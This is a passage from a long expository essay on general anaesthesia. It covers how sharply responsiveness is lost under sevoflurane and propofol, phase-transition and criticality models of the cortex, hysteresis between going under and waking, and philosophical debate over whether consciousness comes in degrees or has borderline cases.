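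Katlowitz and colleagues describe their results as consistent with ideas from both the workspace and recurrent theories, so the recordings give little reason to prefer one over the other. They also built a computer model, a small network with feedback connections. They trained it only to tell two tones apart, but its activity also came to distinguish rare tones from common ones. Disabling the inhibitory connections impaired this ability most. If a patient's brain detects rare tones in the same way, some feedback continues under anaesthesia, and a defender of the recurrent theory would need to explain why that feedback does not produce an experience of the tones.

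## Whether the transition is sharp or gradual

Somewhere near 0.6% sevoflurane, the 40-year-old man goes from answering to not answering. Studies that seem to disagree about how sharp this change is have often measured different things. There are four separate questions:

- In one person, how much extra drug separates nearly always responding from almost never responding?
- In a group, how steeply does the share of people who respond fall as the dose rises?
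- Once brain activity starts to change, does the change take seconds or minutes?
- Does waking up retrace going under, at the same doses and through the same stages?

### One person's curve and a group's curve

Pharmacologists usually describe the fall in responses with the equation

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (C/C50)^γ)

P is the probability that a person responds at concentration C, and C50 is the concentration at which that probability is one half. The exponent γ (gamma), or Hill coefficient, sets the steepness of the curve. The last column below assumes a C50 of 0.6% sevoflurane.

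| γ | P at 10% below C50 | P at 10% above C50 | Concentrations at which P falls from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 38% | 0.39% to 0.93% |
| 20 | 89% | 13% | 0.54% to 0.67% |

With γ = 20, a small increase in the inhaled dose takes the man from answering reliably to hardly answering at all, whereas with γ = 5 the same change requires more than doubling the dose.

A group can have a gentle curve even if everyone in it has a steep one. Suppose five people all have γ = 20, but their C50s are 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.8%. Their probabilities of responding are:

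| Concentration | C50 0.4% | C50 0.5% | C50 0.6% | C50 0.7% | C50 0.8% | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 0% | 18% | 89% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| 0.66% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 76% | 98% | 38% |

The averages are almost exactly what a single person with γ = 5 would produce. So a study that tests each patient at only one concentration, as Cao and colleagues did to find MAC-awake, can't show how steep the change is for any individual.

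The concentration of sevoflurane at which slow waves reach their maximum strength varies widely between people. In 2017, *Investigation of Slow wave Activity Saturation* analysed 393 EEG recordings from people given propofol or an anaesthetic vapour. For sevoflurane, this concentration ranged from 0.24 to 0.9 MAC.

A gentle curve in one person is ambiguous too. If the man answers half the time at 0.6%, he may be in a dim state and struggling with each answer, or he may alternate between spells of answering everything and answering nothing. The equation fits both equally well. To tell them apart, researchers need the order of his hits and misses at a constant dose.

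### How fast brain activity changes

The best-known evidence for an abrupt change comes from electrodes inside the brains of patients receiving propofol. *Rapid fragmentation of neuronal networks at the onset of propofol-induced unconsciousness* (Lewis et al., 2012) reports that patients stopped responding within seconds of the sudden appearance of a brain wave slower than 1 Hz. Earlier work cited in *Neural signatures of α2-Adrenergic agonist-induced unconsciousness and awakening by antagonist* found that monkeys on propofol also lose and regain responsiveness abruptly.

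Slow waves can start suddenly but take a long time to reach full strength. In 2013, the team that did the slow-wave analysis had given 16 healthy volunteers propofol very slowly while recording EEG, with simultaneous functional MRI in 12 of them. Slow-wave power kept rising after the volunteers stopped responding, then levelled off even though the dose was still increasing. On average, it levelled off at a propofol concentration about 1 microgram per millilitre higher than the one at which responses stopped. By then, the scans no longer showed the usual responses of the thalamus and cortex to sounds and painful stimuli. The volunteers' brains therefore kept changing over a wide range of doses at which a behavioural test would have shown no change.

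Chen, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Deactivation Across the Hippocampus‐Thalamus‐mPFC Pathway During Loss of Consciousness*, found a similar combination in rats. They doubled the animals' propofol infusion while recording from an electrode in the frontal cortex and scanning the whole brain. Slow-wave power rose significantly within ten seconds of the start of the change but took about five minutes to plateau. In the scans, activity dipped in the thalamus 40 to 60 seconds before it dipped in the medial prefrontal cortex. Most of the remaining cortex showed no dip, only a gradual rise afterwards. On this evidence, the transition is a sequence of changes lasting a minute or more.

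The rat data do not show that behaviour changed as suddenly as the slow waves. After the dose increase, the team tested the righting reflex only at 2, 5 and 10 minutes, outside the scanner. The proportion of rats that had lost the reflex at those times closely matched the proportion of scans in which slow waves had surged, so the researchers used the surge as their marker for loss of consciousness. The surge is a reasonable marker for aligning the scans, but because the tests were minutes apart, a rat could have lost the reflex well before or after its own surge.

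The clearest human evidence of an uneven transition comes from volunteers given sevoflurane. Pavone and colleagues used each volunteer's hits and misses to estimate how the probability of responding changed over time. This probability rose as well as fell. They analysed the period when it was between 5% and 95%, which lasted at least five minutes. Even while volunteers were still responding, their EEG had less alpha and more frontal beta than before the drug. Pavone and colleagues call the periods without responses an intermediate brain state, because the waking alpha rhythm had faded but the strong frontal alpha of deeper anaesthesia had not appeared. The level of sevoflurane in the brain was probably still changing during some of this time, which may explain part of the unevenness.

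### What a rapid injection hides

How quickly a patient stops responding depends on how fast the drug concentration rises, as well as on the steepness of the dose-response curve. If the concentration in the brain rose steadily from zero to three times C50 in one minute, even the gentle curve, γ = 5, would take a person from a 90% to a 10% chance of responding in 18 seconds. If the same rise took 15 minutes, the change would take four and a half minutes. An anaesthetist who speaks to the patient every half minute would see a sudden loss of response in the first case and a gradual one in the second, although the dose-response curve is identical.

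This is probably why Obert and colleagues could separate the loss of response to voice from the loss of response to pain only when they gave propofol slowly. During the slow inductions, strong alpha and delta waves, which anaesthetists often take as signs of adequate anaesthesia, appeared before patients stopped obeying commands. None of the EEG measures pinpointed the loss of responsiveness, because significant changes were spread over roughly 90 seconds around it.

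Three of the nine patients in the fast group went straight into burst suppression, and the team left them out of the EEG comparison. A rapid injection can move a patient past the intermediate patterns before a monitor has collected enough signal to show them. The recordings by Lewis's team also came from inductions, which anaesthetists normally perform with a rapid injection. In those recordings, slow waves and unresponsiveness began together, but a slower increase in dose might have revealed more intermediate steps.

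Some of the abruptness remains even when the drug is given slowly. In *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition*, Pullon, Warnaby and Sleigh (2022) analysed EEG from what appear to be the same 16 slowly anaesthetised volunteers as in the 2013 experiment. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, some connections between brain regions began to fluctuate more slowly, and then the efficiency of the whole network dropped markedly. In these volunteers, a slow rise in dose produced a sudden change in one measure of brain activity and a gradual change in another.

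### A jump between two states

Moira and Alistair Steyn-Ross and their colleagues proposed that anaesthesia causes a first-order phase transition in the cortex, an abrupt change comparable to water freezing. Their model describes the average activity of large populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Over a range of doses, the cortex in the model has two stable states, one with a high firing rate and one with a low rate. As the drug strengthens inhibition, the high-firing state becomes less stable and eventually disappears, and the cortex drops to the low-firing state.

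A much simpler equation than theirs shows the behaviour:

dx/dt = x − x³ − a

Here x is cortical activity and a is the effect of the drug, measured from the middle of the range in which both states exist. When a = 0, activity can settle at x = 1 or x = −1. As a increases smoothly, the upper state drifts down only slightly at first. It reaches x = 0.58 at a = 0.385, and any further increase in a makes it disappear, so activity suddenly jumps down to about −1.15.

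The equation predicts that after the fall, reducing a to just below 0.385 does not restore the upper state, because the lower one is still stable. Activity jumps back only when a falls to −0.385. At doses in between, the brain's state depends on which state it was in before, which is called hysteresis. The equation also predicts a warning sign called critical slowing. Close to the jump, activity takes longer to settle after a small disturbance. It settles less than half as fast at a = 0.3 as at a = 0. The slower fluctuations in the Pullon volunteers before their networks lost efficiency look like an example of critical slowing.

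Su, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hysteresis in anesthesia and recovery*, note that the Steyn-Ross theory also offers an explanation for the burst of excitation that can precede unresponsiveness. The Steyn-Ross group added more biological detail to the theory after first proposing it. Wang, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2014), in *EEG slow-wave coherence changes in propofol-induced general anesthesia*, tested a version in which propofol reduces direct electrical connections between neurons, and slow waves arise from the network instead of from individual cells.

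The main problem for a simple two-state model is the number of intermediate patterns. A single jump does not explain why slow waves kept growing long after volunteers stopped responding, or why rats at a constant dose can show several different EEG patterns. A model with more than two stable states could fit these findings, but each extra state would make it harder to disprove.

### Moving away from a critical point

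*Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics* (2015) offers a rival account. Tagliazucchi, Chialvo and colleagues start from the idea that the waking cortex operates near a critical point, where activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads everywhere. Near this point, disturbances have long-lasting effects and the brain can move among many patterns of activity. In their account, anaesthesia moves the brain away from the critical point, so disturbances fade sooner and fewer patterns are available.

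In their computer model, each brain region is inactive, active or resting. An inactive region becomes active if the combined input from its active neighbours exceeds a threshold T, or spontaneously with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per step. An active region always rests at the next step, and a resting region has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming inactive again at each step. When T is close to 0.05, activity becomes self-sustaining and most closely resembles real brain scans. This transition is second-order, meaning that activity changes continuously rather than jumping between two competing states.

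The team compared the model with functional MRI from 12 volunteers on propofol, after excluding eight who had moved too much. One measure was the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when a signal's present value does not help predict its later values and higher when fluctuations persist. It fell in the thalamus and parts of the frontal cortex when volunteers stopped responding to instructions, but had not fallen significantly during sedation. In many of the same regions, functional connections also matched the brain's physical wiring less closely.

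These findings fit a departure from criticality, but they don't show how sharp it is. The volunteers were scanned only four times (awake, sedated, unresponsive and recovered), so a steady change between the second and third scans would look the same as a jump.

### Whether anaesthetics stabilise or destabilise the cortex

Researchers can test the two accounts by measuring how quickly the brain recovers from a disturbance. Recovery should become faster if anaesthesia moves the brain away from a critical point, and slower if the brain has two states and is approaching a jump between them. Some published results support the first account and others support the second.

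In *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014) found evidence that cortical activity grew more stable as patients became anaesthetised with propofol. In recordings from the surface of the cortex, many patterns of oscillation were close to instability while the patients were awake.

Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues (2024), in *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex*, found the opposite in two macaques with about 250 electrodes across four areas of cortex. They illustrate what they measured with the equation

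dx/dt = −λx + u(t)

where x is the distance from baseline, u(t) is the stimulus, and λ (lambda) sets the speed of recovery. After the stimulus ends, x falls to 37% of its value in 1/λ seconds. If λ is 10 per second, that takes a tenth of a second, and if λ is 5, it takes twice as long. In the unresponsive monkeys, the estimated recovery time was nearly double the waking value. When the researchers played a tone and followed it with a puff of air, the waking cortex had returned to baseline before the puff arrived. The anaesthetised cortex had not.

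"Destabilised" here means that activity took longer to return to baseline, though it eventually did. Increasing inhibition in simulated networks had the same effect, so a drug that mainly strengthens inhibition can plausibly make a network less stable.

The difference in methods gives some reason to prefer the newer result. Earlier studies estimated stability by predicting each moment of brain activity from the one just before it. When Eisen and colleagues tried this on their own recordings, it predicted activity less accurately than assuming that nothing would change. Their method uses a longer stretch of past activity. In simulated networks whose stability was known, its estimates had a correlation of 0.993 with the true values, compared with 0.714 for the older approach. One earlier study also fitted its model to half-second windows, which contain less than half a cycle of the slow waves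 that dominate under propofol.

Evidence from two monkeys still isn't enough to overturn recordings from people. Dissouky, Bröhl and colleagues describe the effect of propofol on the stability of human brain networks as unclear in *Propofol anesthesia induces a brain state of intermediate consciousness* (2026). The timescales also differ, since Eisen's tones disturbed the cortex for about a second, whereas the MRI fluctuations that Tagliazucchi's team analysed unfold over tens of seconds. Recovery from a disturbance could slow on the shorter timescale while long-lasting correlations disappear on the longer one.

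The monkey data only partly support a two-state jump. *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus* describes a model in which propofol makes the waking state less stable, and connects this with phase transitions. Such theories predict the slower recovery from disturbances seen as the anaesthetic took effect. After the jump, though, the brain should settle into a new stable state and recover quickly again. In the simple equation above, it would recover faster than it did awake. But the monkeys' brains recovered slowly for as long as the animals were unresponsive.

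### Going under and waking up

Patients tend to wake at a lower dose than the one at which they stopped responding. *The Inert Brain* defines neural inertia as the brain's tendency to resist changes in its state of arousal. At doses between the two thresholds, a person may therefore be awake or anaesthetised, depending on which state came first. In 2010, Max Kelz and colleagues introduced the term in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*. They plotted one dose–response curve for animals going under and another for animals recovering, and measured inertia as the area between the curves. Both flies on isoflurane or halothane and mice had a gap between the curves, and genetic changes could alter its size.

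In people, the gap depends on what researchers measure. The 2017 analysis of the 16 volunteers given propofol very slowly found no consistent difference between the concentrations at which they stopped and resumed responding, but their slow waves showed marked hysteresis. In about half the volunteers, slow waves stayed at full strength until the concentration was well below the level at which they had first reached that strength, then collapsed close to the moment of waking.

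Surgical patients showed the same two patterns. The researchers could fit a curve to the waking phase in about 70% of them, and in roughly a third of these the slow waves ended abruptly. The patients with abrupt endings were older, 61 on average compared with 48, and more likely to be confused shortly after waking. Patients whose slow waves faded gradually were more likely to have received sevoflurane than desflurane. They also had shorter and less serious operations, so the choice of anaesthetic may not explain the gradual fading.

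Kim, Moon and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms of hysteresis in human brain networks during transitions of consciousness*, looked directly for hysteresis under sevoflurane. Seven volunteers breathed concentrations of 0.4%, 0.6% and then 0.8% or more, which the researchers then lowered. Every 30 seconds the volunteers heard a recorded instruction to squeeze one hand twice. The researchers measured how many connections the EEG network had and how closely their layout resembled the waking layout. When they plotted these two quantities against each other, the network's path into unresponsiveness differed from its path out, most of all for rhythms of 9 to 11 Hz. The two paths also differed in fifteen volunteers given ketamine.

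This is evidence that waking does not retrace the path of going under, but not that the two happen at different drug concentrations in the brain, because neither axis of the graph shows the dose. Each person's loop also had only four points (before the drug, before responses stopped, during unresponsiveness and after responses returned), and a shape drawn through four noisy measurements will nearly always enclose some area.

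Kim and colleagues explain the loop by explosive synchronisation, in which the parts of a network synchronise all at once instead of a few at a time. In their model, the network's influence on each region is multiplied by R^Z, where R runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the region is already synchronised with the rest. If R is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5 when Z = 1 but only 0.06 when Z = 4. With a high Z, scattered regions have little effect on each other until they are nearly synchronised, and then they synchronise abruptly. Raising Z makes the transition more abrupt and the loop wider. The researchers propose that Z corresponds to the exponent γ in the dose–response equation. If so, people with the steepest individual curves should also have the widest gap between going under and waking, which an experiment could test.

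Other EEG findings show that recovering consciousness resembles losing it in some respects. In *Electroencephalogram signatures of loss and recovery of consciousness from propofol* (2013), alpha waves were strongest at the troughs of the slow waves during both transitions, but at the peaks during deep unresponsiveness. Recovery can also include a stage that loss does not. In 2018, Lewis and colleagues reported that people coming round from propofol can enter a state, shortly before they respond again, in which the brain blocks sensory signals much as it does in sleep. Among Pavone's volunteers on sevoflurane, theta activity was stronger during spells of responding than during spells of not responding as anaesthesia deepened, but not as it lightened.

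### The delay between blood and brain

Much of the gap between the drug concentrations at which people go under and wake could come from measuring the drug in the breath instead of the brain. Suppose a man's brain has no inertia, so he stops responding when the concentration in his brain rises above 0.6% and starts again when it falls below 0.6%. If the concentration in his breath changes by 0.05 percentage points a minute and his brain lags three minutes behind, the monitor will read 0.75% when he stops responding and 0.45% when he starts again. Plotted against the monitor reading, his responses will form a loop that could be mistaken for inertia.

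Researchers try to remove this effect by estimating the drug's concentration in the brain from a model of how fast it moves there from the blood. The result depends heavily on the delay they assume. If the delay is too short, part of the loop remains and looks like neural inertia, but choosing the delay that makes the loop vanish may also remove real inertia. In Obert's patients, the estimated brain concentration of propofol when they stopped reacting to pain was 4.6 micrograms per millilitre after a fast injection and 2.6 after a slow one. The fast group was younger, which explains some of the difference, but an inaccurate delay during rapid injection may explain much of the rest.

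The slow-wave results are harder to attribute to a wrong delay. A wrong delay should distort the concentrations for slow waves and for responses in the same direction, yet only the slow waves showed consistent hysteresis. The comparison is imperfect because slow waves level off at higher concentrations, where the drug level may be changing faster, so the same wrong delay would cause a larger error.

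One way to control for drug delay is to hold each dose until the concentration in the brain catches up. Su and colleagues gave two mice isoflurane at 1.5%, 2.5% and 1.5% again, for 20 minutes each, while recording from the prefrontal cortex. Burst suppression at 1.5% was more extensive after the 2.5% dose than before it. The team concludes that drug delay can't fully explain this, because 20 minutes is enough for the inhaled and exhaled concentrations to match. But even then, the brain may still have been releasing drug it took up at 2.5%. In people, sevoflurane took more than half an hour to equilibrate between blood and brain, though mice are probably faster. Animals in burst suppression are also already deeply anaesthetised, so the result concerns the depth of anaesthesia, not whether the animal is awake.

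### Switching at a constant dose

*Analysis of stochastic fluctuations in responsiveness* found that individual mice and zebrafish switched at random between responding and not responding, even though the concentration of anaesthetic around them was fixed. The mice were in a chamber of anaesthetic vapour and the zebrafish were in water containing propofol. An animal was more likely to stay in its current state than to change. The dose alone therefore does not determine an animal's state. If it did, the animal's responses should have settled down once the drug had spread evenly.

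Stickiness, the tendency to stay in the current state, can produce hysteresis even when the drug acts without delay. If each animal at a given dose has a 5% chance of switching state, in either direction, between one test and the next, half of any group will eventually be responsive. After five tests, however, 80% will be responsive if they all began awake, but only 20% if they all began anaesthetised. After 30 tests, the figures are 52% and 48%.

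Wasilczuk, Meng and McKinstry-Wu (2022), in *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time*, tested this random-switching explanation in individual mice on isoflurane and found inertia that shrank with time. Random switching would produce that result, but so would a drug slowly reaching equilibrium in the brain, so waiting longer at each dose can't by itself distinguish these explanations. The sequence of responses after equilibrium is better evidence for stickiness, because if an animal keeps switching both ways once the drug level is constant, changes in that level can't be the cause.

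Brain activity also switches between patterns without any change in dose. *Metastability of Neuronal Dynamics during General Anesthesia* describes rats on constant isoflurane whose brain rhythms often stayed the same for 8 to 12 minutes and then shifted spontaneously, for example from a peak near 6 Hz to one near 2 Hz. Several patterns were possible at each dose, and the same pattern could occur at more than one dose. A higher dose seems to change how long the brain stays in each pattern. If so, the average over many minutes or many animals would change smoothly with dose even though each brain switches abruptly.

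Something similar may explain why Pavone's volunteers responded unevenly and why the Turku men drifted in and out on a steady dose. In both groups, a person described as "half responsive" could have been alternating between two states. The human recordings don't establish this, because nobody has shown that the drug level in these volunteers' brains was as constant as in the mice.

### Responsiveness and experience

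The dose–response curves, the righting reflex and the animals' hysteresis all concern responsiveness. Sanders and Maze (2013), in *Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia*, defend responsiveness as a measure because it is observable and similar across species, but they list it separately from unconsciousness and disconnection. A fly that recovers at a lower dose than the one that immobilised it shows inertia in whatever controls its movements, but this does not show when experience ends in flies or other animals, including humans.

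The researchers who identified the plateau in slow waves interpret it as the end of connected consciousness, the point at which a person stops perceiving the outside world, because the volunteers' brains no longer responded to sound and pain in the usual way. On sevoflurane, the plateau occurred at about 0.7 MAC on average, or roughly 1.4% for the 40-year-old. If the interpretation is right, he might still register sounds at more than twice the dose at which he stops answering. But the scans that support it came from people on propofol, and Katlowitz's surgical patients still had responses to speech in the hippocampus under that drug, so the isolation may not be complete. A person might also still dream after reaching the plateau, since dreams need no outside input.

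Trafton's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* (2026) reports that Eisen and Earl Miller's team found the same destabilisation of neural dynamics in animals given propofol, ketamine or dexmedetomidine. The study itself, *Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics*, describes the effect as similar despite the drugs' different molecular actions. Miller suggests that a monitor could use this signal to measure "how unconscious you are". But people on ketamine often report vivid experiences, and most of the men who became unresponsive on dexmedetomidine in Turku reported dreams. A signal common to all three drugs is therefore more likely to track disconnection or unresponsiveness than the absence of experience.

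Measures of criticality do distinguish ketamine from propofol. In *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, cortical recordings from a macaque on ketamine resembled those from normal waking, while propofol cut the rate of coordinated bursts of activity to about a tenth. This makes closeness to a critical point a better candidate for a sign of experience. It remains only a candidate because the recordings came from one animal, which could not report any experience, and some people on propofol also describe dreams.

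Spontaneous switching between brain states could matter most for experience, if it happens in patients. Li and Hudetz (2026) describe a "paradoxical" state in which the deeply anaesthetised cortex briefly shows weak delta waves and complex activity. A patient passing through such states might have intermittent experiences at a constant dose without responding. Researchers could test this by holding volunteers at one light dose, waking them from different spontaneous brain states, and comparing what they report.

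## Whether experience itself can fade by degrees

A gradual change in the brain under anaesthesia doesn't establish that experience itself fades gradually. If slow waves grow for several minutes as the dose rises, the patient's experience might fade over those minutes, or it might stay vivid and then stop. The brain measurements could be the same in both cases. Some anaesthetists describe consciousness itself as a continuum, as in Scientific American's *Consciousness Is a Continuum, and Scientists Are Starting to Measure It*, and they may be right.

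### Three meanings of "fading"

To say that the 40-year-old man's experience fades as he breathes sevoflurane could mean any of three things:

- His experience contains less. Sounds grow faint, he notices fewer things and his thoughts become simpler.
- He is conscious to a lower degree. He has less of whatever makes a person feel anything at all, and not just less to feel.
- He is for a time a borderline case. There is no fact of the matter about whether he is having any experience, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

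In *The Light & the Room*, the philosopher Andrew Lee uses the common metaphor of consciousness as a light inside a room to distinguish three cases. Emptying the room represents a change in what a person experiences, while dimming the light represents the person becoming less conscious. A borderline case would be a light that is neither definitely on nor definitely off, which excludes a dim light because it is still on.

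Nobody disputes that experience can contain less. The other two claims are controversial, and either could be true without the other. Lee points out that mass comes in degrees, but everything either has mass or has none. A property can also have borderline cases without coming in degrees. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, notes that cars, bicycles and buses all seem to be vehicles to the same extent, yet a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle.

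Doctors' uncertainty about a patient does not make the patient a borderline case in this sense. An anaesthetist may be unable to tell whether a patient is dreaming even when the patient definitely is.

### One scale or several

Researchers often rank waking, sedation, anaesthesia and coma as levels on a single scale. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen objected to this in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). Being conscious means having a subjective point of view, and they doubted that one creature could have more of one than another. Hohwy says in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness* that a person is always either conscious or not, though how much they are conscious of and what they do with it vary.

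Bayne, Hohwy and Owen also argued that many states of consciousness have no natural order. Lindsay's volunteers on light propofol could understand words and press the right button, while someone dreaming on ketamine may have far more vivid experiences but be unable to answer at all. It is hard to say which is at the higher level. Bayne and his colleagues proposed describing each state on several dimensions instead. Some dimensions concern the contents of experience, such as whether a person can take in only simple features or also objects and meanings. Others concern whether the person can attend to those contents, reason about them or act on them.

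Lee replies that a property can have several dimensions and still come in degrees. Athleticism involves speed, strength and endurance, but some people are plainly more athletic than others. Invented scores out of ten show how this could work for consciousness:

| Person | Richness of experience | Control over thought and action | Total | Total if richness counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
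| Awake | 9 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Lightly sedated and answering | 5 | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| Dreaming on ketamine | 8 | 1 | 9 | 25 |

The waking person ranks highest however the dimensions are weighted, but the order of the other two depends on how much weight richness gets. So consciousness could have several dimensions and still come in degrees, though some pairs of states may have no ranking.

The objection about points of view is also weaker than it looks. Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that "more conscious" makes sense because "conscious" can work like adjectives that require only a minimum amount of something, such as "wet". Any water at all makes a road wet, but one road can be wetter than another. In the same way, a person might either have a point of view or lack one, and still have more or less of whatever produces it.

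These replies show that the idea of degrees of consciousness is coherent, but not that consciousness actually comes in degrees. Lee himself thinks the question can't be answered until someone works out what consciousness is. Richness and control might turn out to describe only what a person experiences, not how conscious they are.

For now, it is better to describe anaesthesia along several dimensions than with a single number. Patients can lose responsiveness, memory and contact with their surroundings separately, and a single number doesn't show which they have lost.

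### The case against borderline consciousness

Many philosophers cannot make sense of a borderline case of consciousness. Peter Carruthers, in the blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, describes a patient on a hospital trolley as the anaesthetic takes effect. Even being barely awake definitely feels like something. If there is no state between feeling like something and feeling like nothing, experience must end abruptly, however faint it has become.

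Michael Antony turned this intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). In Schwitzgebel's summary, a person who understands a vague concept must be able to imagine a series of cases that runs gradually from one side to the other. For "bald", the series consists of men with less and less hair. Antony argues that "conscious" has no equivalent of hair. Having a point of view won't work, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of active neurons won't work either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral about whether consciousness is physical.

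The argument depends on the premise that a limit on what people can imagine is a limit on what can exist. Schwitzgebel replies that people may have an incomplete grasp of the concept of consciousness. He suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that everything was either alive or not. Chemistry later gave gold a sharp definition, and biology found viruses, which are hard to classify as living or non-living. Antony allows that the concept of consciousness could change in a similar way.

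Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, offers a more careful version. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense, and denies only that there can be borderline cases. His argument has three steps:

1. Every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. Among ordinary European men, for instance, "five foot ten" shows why someone is a borderline case of "tall".
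2. No physical description could do this for consciousness. It is conceivable that a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but without experience, could fit the same description, and a zombie is definitely not conscious.
3. Descriptions of experience don't do it either. "Slowly falling asleep" sounds promising, but it is compatible with a precise cut-off that the sleeper fails to notice.

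Many philosophers reject the second step because they doubt that zombies are conceivable in the sense the argument needs. The first step is just as questionable, because it requires every borderline case to have a description that users of the word could recognise, and nature may contain borderline cases that nobody can yet describe. Simon allows that future concepts might supply the missing description if Russellian monism is true. On that view, physics describes how matter behaves but not its inner nature, and consciousness depends on the inner nature. He also leaves open whether consciousness could be indeterminate in some way other than vagueness. So even if his argument works, it does not guarantee that there is always a definite answer about the man on sevoflurane.

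### The case for it

Schwitzgebel starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between what is conscious and what isn't, or there are borderline cases. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive.

A sharp line between conscious and unconscious states is hard to find in the brain. Workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to the sharing of information, which comes in degrees, and doesn't specify exactly how much sharing is needed. Lee imagines a brain that loses one atom at a time. The person is conscious at the start and not at the end, so if there are no borderline cases, the removal of one particular atom must end all experience.

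Those who think experience ends abruptly could compare its loss to a beam that bends a little under a growing load and then snaps. Schwitzgebel replies that many of a beam's properties change together when it snaps. Under anaesthesia, brain activity and behaviour often don't change together, since slow brain waves keep growing long after responses stop. Someone could insist that experience ends suddenly while little else changes, but then experience would seem to make almost no difference to memory, attention or behaviour. A snapping beam also passes through intermediate states when examined closely enough.

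This reply is incomplete for anaesthesia, because researchers have mostly timed the loss of responses, and no one knows when experience ends. A sudden, coordinated change might happen at a dose where nobody has looked for it. Schwitzgebel's claim still stands, because he needs only a lack of evidence that such a change always occurs, but the anaesthesia data don't strongly support it.

Alternatively, experience could shrink to almost nothing before it stops. Schwitzgebel imagines a visual field that contracts to a single grey dot, which then goes out. He calls this the "luminous penny" view, because having one penny is only slightly different from being broke, but still different. He objects that a brain in transition is large and complicated, and unlikely to produce exactly the smallest possible experience. This is one of his weaker points, because nobody knows how little brain activity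 the smallest experience would need, or whether experience would have to shrink that far before it stopped.

The argument depends most on the premise that anything with a graded basis has a vague boundary, which is not true in general. The concentration of sevoflurane in a breath changes smoothly, but at any moment it is either above 0.6% or not. Schwitzgebel must therefore mean that there is no reason for experience to begin at one exact value. That is plausible if, as he assumes, experience consists in something the brain does. It is less plausible if experience is a separate property that laws of nature tie to the brain, because those laws could be exact. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, points out that on this view a slight adjustment to one fundamental particle could determine whether something is conscious, which he finds deeply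 implausible.

Michael Tye finds both sides compelling. A review of his 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the conflict. A faint experience is still definitely an experience, just as a dim light is still definitely a light, yet if experience is physical, it seems that it must have borderline cases. Tye proposes that all matter has a basic ingredient of consciousness without borderline cases, and that only the arrangement needed for a conscious creature is vague. This accommodates both intuitions, but it requires a new basic property of matter for which there is no independent evidence.

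The remaining obstacle is that nobody can imagine what a borderline state would be like. Schwitzgebel considers the demand to imagine one paradoxical. If the state felt a definite way, it would not be borderline, so people should be unable to imagine it whether or not such states exist, and the failure is not evidence either way. For anyone who thinks that experience consists in brain activity, Schwitzgebel's argument is the more persuasive, but it leaves open where borderline states occur and how long they last. Going under anaesthesia is only one of his candidates, and the borderline period there could last several minutes or a few thousandths of a second.

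The question could also lack an answer because the word "conscious" may not refer to one definite brain property. David Papineau, whose view Schwitzgebel discusses, argues that it could refer to any of several. Suppose that feedback between sensory areas continues at higher doses of anaesthetic than information sharing across the whole brain does. At a dose that stopped only the sharing, a patient would be conscious in one sense of the word but not in the other, and no further fact would settle which sense is the right one. Schwitzgebel is less convinced that the word is ambiguous in this way.

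### One induction, step by step

Suppose the man goes under slowly. At first he is drowsy, the anaesthetist's voice seems far away, and he loses track of what she is telling him. His experience is diminished on anyone's account, because it contains less and he has less control over it. But a confused and hazy state still feels like something, so it isn't a borderline case of experience.

A few minutes later he stops squeezing her hand. His behaviour has certainly changed, and his experience has probably diminished further, but the missing squeeze is no sign that his experience has gone.

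Then he dreams that he is on a beach with his daughter. He has lost contact with the operating room, but the dream may be more vivid and coherent than his drowsy thoughts a few minutes before. It is unclear whether he has moved down or up on a single scale, but with several dimensions we can simply say that he has less contact and control and richer content.

The dose rises, the surgeon operates, and the man later wakes with nothing to report from the time after the beach. This is the only stage at which the absence of experience is a serious possibility, but he may instead have had a faint experience, or a vivid dream that he forgot. He may also have passed through a borderline state, or stayed in one for some time.

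A patient can't tell from memory whether he had an experience and forgot it, had none, or was in a borderline state. The first two both leave a blank, and the third would be no easier to recall, because he would have to remember how it felt and there was no definite way it felt. If he remembers a vague greyness, he is remembering a definite experience of something vague. Some of the Turku volunteers were sure they had experienced something but could give no details. Their reports are not evidence of borderline consciousness either, since a forgotten dream would leave the same impression.

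He also couldn't have settled the matter by paying attention to his own mind as he went under. Noticing an experience is itself an experience, so he would have been conscious every time he managed to check. Once the checks stopped, he couldn't have told whether his experience had stopped too or only his ability to check. Introspection is unreliable at the edge of experience even in someone fully awake. Tye once suggested the example of a listener who hears quieter and quieter tones until he can't tell whether he heard the last one. Simon replies that the listener could be uncertain even if there was a precise point at which he stopped hearing.

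A well-supported theory of consciousness could do better. Schwitzgebel imagines that we know workspace theory is true, and that a workspace of one size is definitely conscious while a much smaller one definitely isn't. Researchers could then measure the workspace in the man's brain during the operation and see whether its size fell between the two. They would not need him to remember anything, but they would first have to establish the theory in people who can report their experiences.

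## What brain death is and whether any experience could remain

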